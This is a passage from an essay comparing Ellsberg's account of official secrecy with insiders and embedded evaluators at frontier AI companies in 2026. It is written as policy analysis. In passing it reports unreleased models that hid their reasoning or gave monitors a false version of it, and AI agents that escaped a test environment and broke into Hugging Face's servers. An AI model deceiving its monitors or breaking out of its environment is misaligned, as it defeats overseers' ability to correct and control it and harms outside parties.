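In *Secrecy, Whistleblowing*, Ellsberg also argued that national security agencies and their contractors produce fewer whistleblowers than other government departments or private corporations, even though they hide their mistakes better and those mistakes are more catastrophic. He blamed much of this on the mystique of secrecy, which makes telling secrets look unpatriotic. That essay is about whether insiders will tell the public what they know, while the speech to Kissinger is about whether they can still learn from people who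 know less. Someone can do one without the other, as when a leaker publishes thousands of pages but still thinks outsiders are fools.

Michael's argument relies on insiders' good judgement, since he assumes that their private estimates are more sober than their company's public statements. His father's speech gives some reason for caution about that. An insider may trust an internal estimate too much because it is secret, and the public may trust the insider too much for the same reason. Giving up millions of dollars shows that a person is sincere, but sincere people can be wrong. An insider who says only that others would be worried if they had seen the same results is asking for the kind of trust that the blogger in the Sony dispute warned against. If the insider can publish the estimate and its reasoning, outsiders can look for mistakes and may teach the insider something.

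## Where the comparison with AI companies holds and where it fails

Insiders at frontier AI companies know much that the public does not, and the gap seems to have grown during 2026. In September, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reported that the big companies work with models weeks before anyone else sees them, and have early training data on future models months in advance. In November, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on accounts from more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside those two companies. They said both companies had unreleased models that were far more powerful than their public ones and had proved difficult or even impossible to control in internal tests. Some of the most advanced models hid their reasoning, or wrote a false version of it for the people monitoring them.

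Outsiders do learn some of what these models can do. An Anthropic mathematician used one to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous math problem more than 150 years old. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. But triumphs and accidents are a poor sample of what a model usually does.

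### How long the secrets last

The officials Ellsberg described could keep a secret for decades, whereas AI companies have usually kept theirs for only months, because they make money by releasing models. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who now leads a forecasting group, told the interviewer Luisa Rodriguez in September 2025 that if OpenAI had an exciting breakthrough, the breakthrough would probably be in a product from OpenAI or a competitor about six months later.

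Outsiders can sometimes check claims about an AI company's secret work within months, whereas Kissinger's critics had no check that quick. In January 2025, some AI enthusiasts took excited posts by OpenAI employees as a sign that the company had secretly built artificial general intelligence (AI that can do any intellectual task a human can). Nolan (2025) reported in *Sam Altman tells AI fans to lower their expectations* that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, denied this and told them to cut their expectations a hundredfold. That April, OpenAI released o3, the model behind much of the excitement, and users could see for themselves that he was right.

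Releases should also correct insiders' judgment of their models. An employee who overrates an unreleased model finds out within months, when it is released and users start complaining about it. Ellsberg thought an official needed two or three years to learn the limits of secret information, while AI employees may learn a similar lesson several times a year.

All this depends on the model being released. According to Mills, people at both companies are debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, but added that the company may slow down or hold back. OpenAI pointed to new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Either company could have good reasons for a delay, but outsiders would still have to wait longer to check what insiders say.

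A delay also hides more when progress is faster. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises an assessment by METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models and whose staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic. Their best guess was that the company's recent progress was roughly twice as fast as its progress between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. If that is right, a six-month delay now hides about as much progress as a year's delay did before. Kokotajlo could accept a six-month delay while progress was slow, but he called it unacceptable if a company had fully automated its AI research, because nobody outside would know what had been going on in the data centre.

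### What using a model can teach

Officials in 1968 read reports about a war on the other side of the world, while an employee at an AI company can give an unreleased model a hard problem and watch what it does. That is much better evidence than most intelligence reports. An employee who has used the model is right to trust that evidence over the guess of someone who hasn't, on the narrow question of what the model can do.

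Insiders' advantage shrinks even on closely related questions. In a 2025 METR study, experienced programmers worked more slowly with AI tools but believed the tools had sped them up. Kokotajlo had met AI company employees who thought AI had already doubled their overall rate of progress, and he took the study as a sign that they were biased. METR's later estimate of a doubling doesn't show that they were right, because it covers the period after October 2025. The 2025 study doesn't prove them wrong either, since most of its participants had little practice with the tools and were working on large, established codebases. But it does show that people can use a tool every day and misjudge how it affects their work.

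Even the best internal evidence can be hard to interpret. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that much of the confidential evidence its evaluators saw had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers were also very unsure about it. A model that gives a false account of its reasoning makes this worse, because researchers get part of their evidence from the model they are assessing. Intelligence officers have the same problem when a source is a double agent.

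Access to a model is much less informative about law, politics and work. Axios contrasts an Anthropic data scientist, who watches models improve all day and discusses them all evening with people like himself, with an ordinary manager, who uses AI for searches and emails and doesn't understand the fuss. The manager is missing something about next year's models, but she knows which of her decisions need a signature, which clients insist on talking to a person, and which of her company's records are wrong, all of which affect how much a better model would change her work. Similarly, no internal test would have predicted the backlash over data centres, which showed AI companies how fast public opinion could turn against them.

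Dean Ball, the main staff drafter of the Trump administration's 2025 plan for AI, makes a more general version of this point. In Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*, a podcast episode from mid-2026, he describes a society as an information processing system in which everyone works in parallel on how to handle each new AI capability. A small group that makes the decisions alone loses most of that work.

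### Beliefs people bring with them

Insiders and outsiders seem to believe different things about AI. Kokotajlo's scenario *AI 2027* describes AI overtaking humans within a few years, and he told Rodriguez that it seems less wild to people at the big companies and that many of them expect something like it. The difference may not come from access to inside information, since people who already think AI will transform the world are more likely to apply for jobs building it.

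In September 2026 Samuel Marks, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, wrote that more senior employees are generally more worried about human extinction, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*. If access causes the worry, this pattern is expected, since senior people presumably see more. But many of them joined when fewer people took the idea seriously, so they may have been unusually worried from the start. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from Anthropic to warn the public, had worked there for only four months, so either access changed his views quickly or he arrived worried.

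Researchers could distinguish between the two explanations by surveying people before they joined and again a year later, along with similar people who never joined. No such survey has turned up, nor any set of forecasts that compares the two groups.

Ball joined OpenAI because he had concluded that he couldn't think clearly about frontier companies without being inside one. Ellsberg expected Kissinger to overrate secret information after getting it, but Ball valued it highly before he had it. He may be right to, since he wants to work on how companies use models internally, which outsiders know little about. He is still free to write publicly about AI policy, so readers can see whether he starts to treat outsiders' arguments differently.

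Ellsberg's insider wonders what an outsider would say if he knew the same secrets, and Anthropic has also had a partial answer to that question. METR's evaluators read the private version of the company's August 2026 risk report, along with a lot of other internal data. They agreed in METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the company's models of 15 July posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Anthropic can't attribute that disagreement to METR's not having seen the confidential material.

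There is no direct evidence that AI insiders hold outsiders in contempt or have stopped listening to them. The clearest complaint of this kind came from several employees, who told Mills that their own executives had become out of touch with how serious the safety risks are. Those executives can see whatever the employees see, so if they aren't listening, the reason is more likely to be their power or the pressure to make money than secret information.

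### What employees can say

A government official who leaks secrets can go to prison, and prosecutors tried to imprison Ellsberg. An AI company employee usually signs a nondisclosure agreement and mainly risks dismissal and a lawsuit for breaking it, although stealing trade secrets can be a crime. Employees may also own shares in the company, which gives them a financial reason to protect it.

The larger difference is in what they can say when someone asks. An employee with a nondisclosure agreement can answer, "I can't talk about that." An official whose clearance is itself secret may need a cover story, because even refusing to answer would reveal that there was something to hide. Ellsberg's claim that insiders have to lie therefore fits AI companies badly, since their employees usually don't need a cover story.

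Employees can also publish their conclusions without the evidence, and some have done so bluntly. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science (research on making AI systems do what people intend) at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. He added that the company has no plan yet for making superintelligence safe. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) lists the names on a public statement by employees of frontier AI companies. By 28 July the statement had 1,134 signatories, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI and 191 from Google. Anthropic's chief executive and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI signed under their own names. Nearly a quarter of the signatories, 267 people, signed anonymously, and some of them may have feared for their jobs.

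Coxon, by contrast, said that many executives and senior researchers choose their words in the press to sound sensible, and that he had heard the same people express fear in private. This is one former employee's account, but there is a written example of something similar. In August Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company privately gave a central estimate just under two, which it thought more likely too high than too low, but also considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. The public sentence was a fair summary of the best estimate, but it left readers more confident than the company was, on a question where they had no other source.

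Critics suspect that AI companies exaggerate the danger to raise their valuations and attract regulation that would favour them. Owning shares could give an employee a motive to sound either alarmed or calm, so tone alone is weak evidence. Axios says that the warnings are impossible to validate, but that ignoring them seems reckless because insiders see unreleased models. That is a reasonable argument for investigating the warnings, but a weaker one for believing any particular number, because a person can see an unreleased model and still be bad at predicting its effects.

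### Evaluators on the inside

Both companies have responded by giving some outside assessors, called embedded evaluators, access similar to an employee's. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains that ordinary testing wasn't enough because outside testers often saw a model only shortly before its release, while the Hugging Face incident arose much earlier in development. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) adds that the company can't publish some information because it would help malicious people or is commercially sensitive. The company wants evaluators to examine that information and report reasoned conclusions.

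METR's staff held about fifteen interviews at Anthropic and took no payment. They could freely publish their main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers move faster. METR was allowed to disclose the redactions, and published a list of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, wrote that the report led many people to expect faster progress. Those readers had to rely on METR's word instead of Anthropic's.

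At OpenAI, Altman promised similar access in September. In early October the company fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Chan (2026) reports both sides in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. OpenAI said that the three had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Korbak said the company told him he was fired for how he communicated with METR, which it had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident. He said talking to METR was his job. Balesni worked with other companies on keeping AI systems monitorable. In their joint letter, the three say he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing anything.

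Outsiders can't judge who is right without seeing what the researchers shared, which is the information OpenAI wants to protect. The three researchers also fear that their dismissals have made former colleagues less willing to disagree openly about safety, which could happen even if the dismissals were justified. An employee who doesn't know which conversations with an evaluator are allowed will probably say less, so a clear written rule would help in either case.

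The terms OpenAI set in November are stricter than many safety researchers expected. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as assessors. Six people from Apollo will work inside the company for four months. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), if an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, who founded a safety research group, complained that no assessor can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for such work, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

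Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes another restriction, under which Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so. The rule keeps rumours out of the reports, but it gives OpenAI some control over the findings that are hardest to get any other way.

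An embedded evaluator becomes an insider in at least one of Ellsberg's senses. METR's staff must now keep secrets, and they write that some redactions are hard even to describe without revealing what Anthropic removed. When an outsider disputes their estimate, they will sometimes have to wonder whether he would agree if he had seen the material they can't show him.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, thinks METR was already too close to Anthropic before it began working inside the company. METR had disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would probably have to give up the audit, and that Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time.

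These are serious objections to calling METR a regulator, but they are weaker evidence that it has started to think like Anthropic, because it publicly disagreed with the company about the warning threshold. Unlike an official, an evaluator also has the job of telling outsiders as much as the terms allow. Still, Ellsberg predicted that within about two weeks a new insider would start thinking outsiders were fools, and a published assessment would reveal little about whether that had happened.

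Evaluators can't replace the other outsiders either, because they are AI specialists. They can point out a gap in a company's monitoring, but they know little more than its staff about how a court, a school or a trade union will respond to a new model.

### When the secrets are official

In some cases the comparison is becoming literal. In June 2026 the White House issued an executive order under which companies can voluntarily give the US government access to certain models before anyone else. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence and security institute RUSI, points out that a classified threshold determines which models the order covers. RUSI accepts that governments can have good reasons to see a model early, but it objects that outsiders cannot see the criteria, whereas the European Union's AI Office gets its powers to evaluate models from a published law.

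Ball objected to the same programme before he joined OpenAI. Its details were to be classified, and the intelligence agencies, in practice the NSA, would run most of it. He feared that officials would test models the public doesn't know exist, against standards that nobody may disclose. Outsiders then couldn't advise officials, whether or not officials would have listened, because they wouldn't know there was anything to advise on.

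Ten days after the order, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic to suspend access to two of its models for all foreign nationals, including its own employees. Anthropic cut off every customer to avoid compliance problems, and access returned on 1 July. The directive divided the company's staff by citizenship, much as a security clearance might. A foreign researcher who had helped build one of the models would lose access to it.

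In December the companies had secrets similar to those Ellsberg had known. They had found weaknesses in cryptography through their AI research and reported them to the government. In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI said they had restricted access to the findings. The *New York Times* had reported that the NSA asked both companies to pause this research and leave any further work to a small team coordinating with the agency, but the companies did not announce a pause in their statement.

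Secrecy is easier to defend here than for a company's training methods, because publishing a weakness before anyone has fixed it helps attackers. But one of Kantrowitz's examples, the NSA's objection to open research on codes, comes from the same field, and the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser has now made a related argument. She favours careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research, because nobody can assume such discoveries will stay inside one country or a few companies. Cryptographers without access to the findings still have to advise governments and banks on how quickly to replace their codes. Officials who have read the findings will have to weigh that advice, which is the difficulty Ellsberg described to Kissinger.
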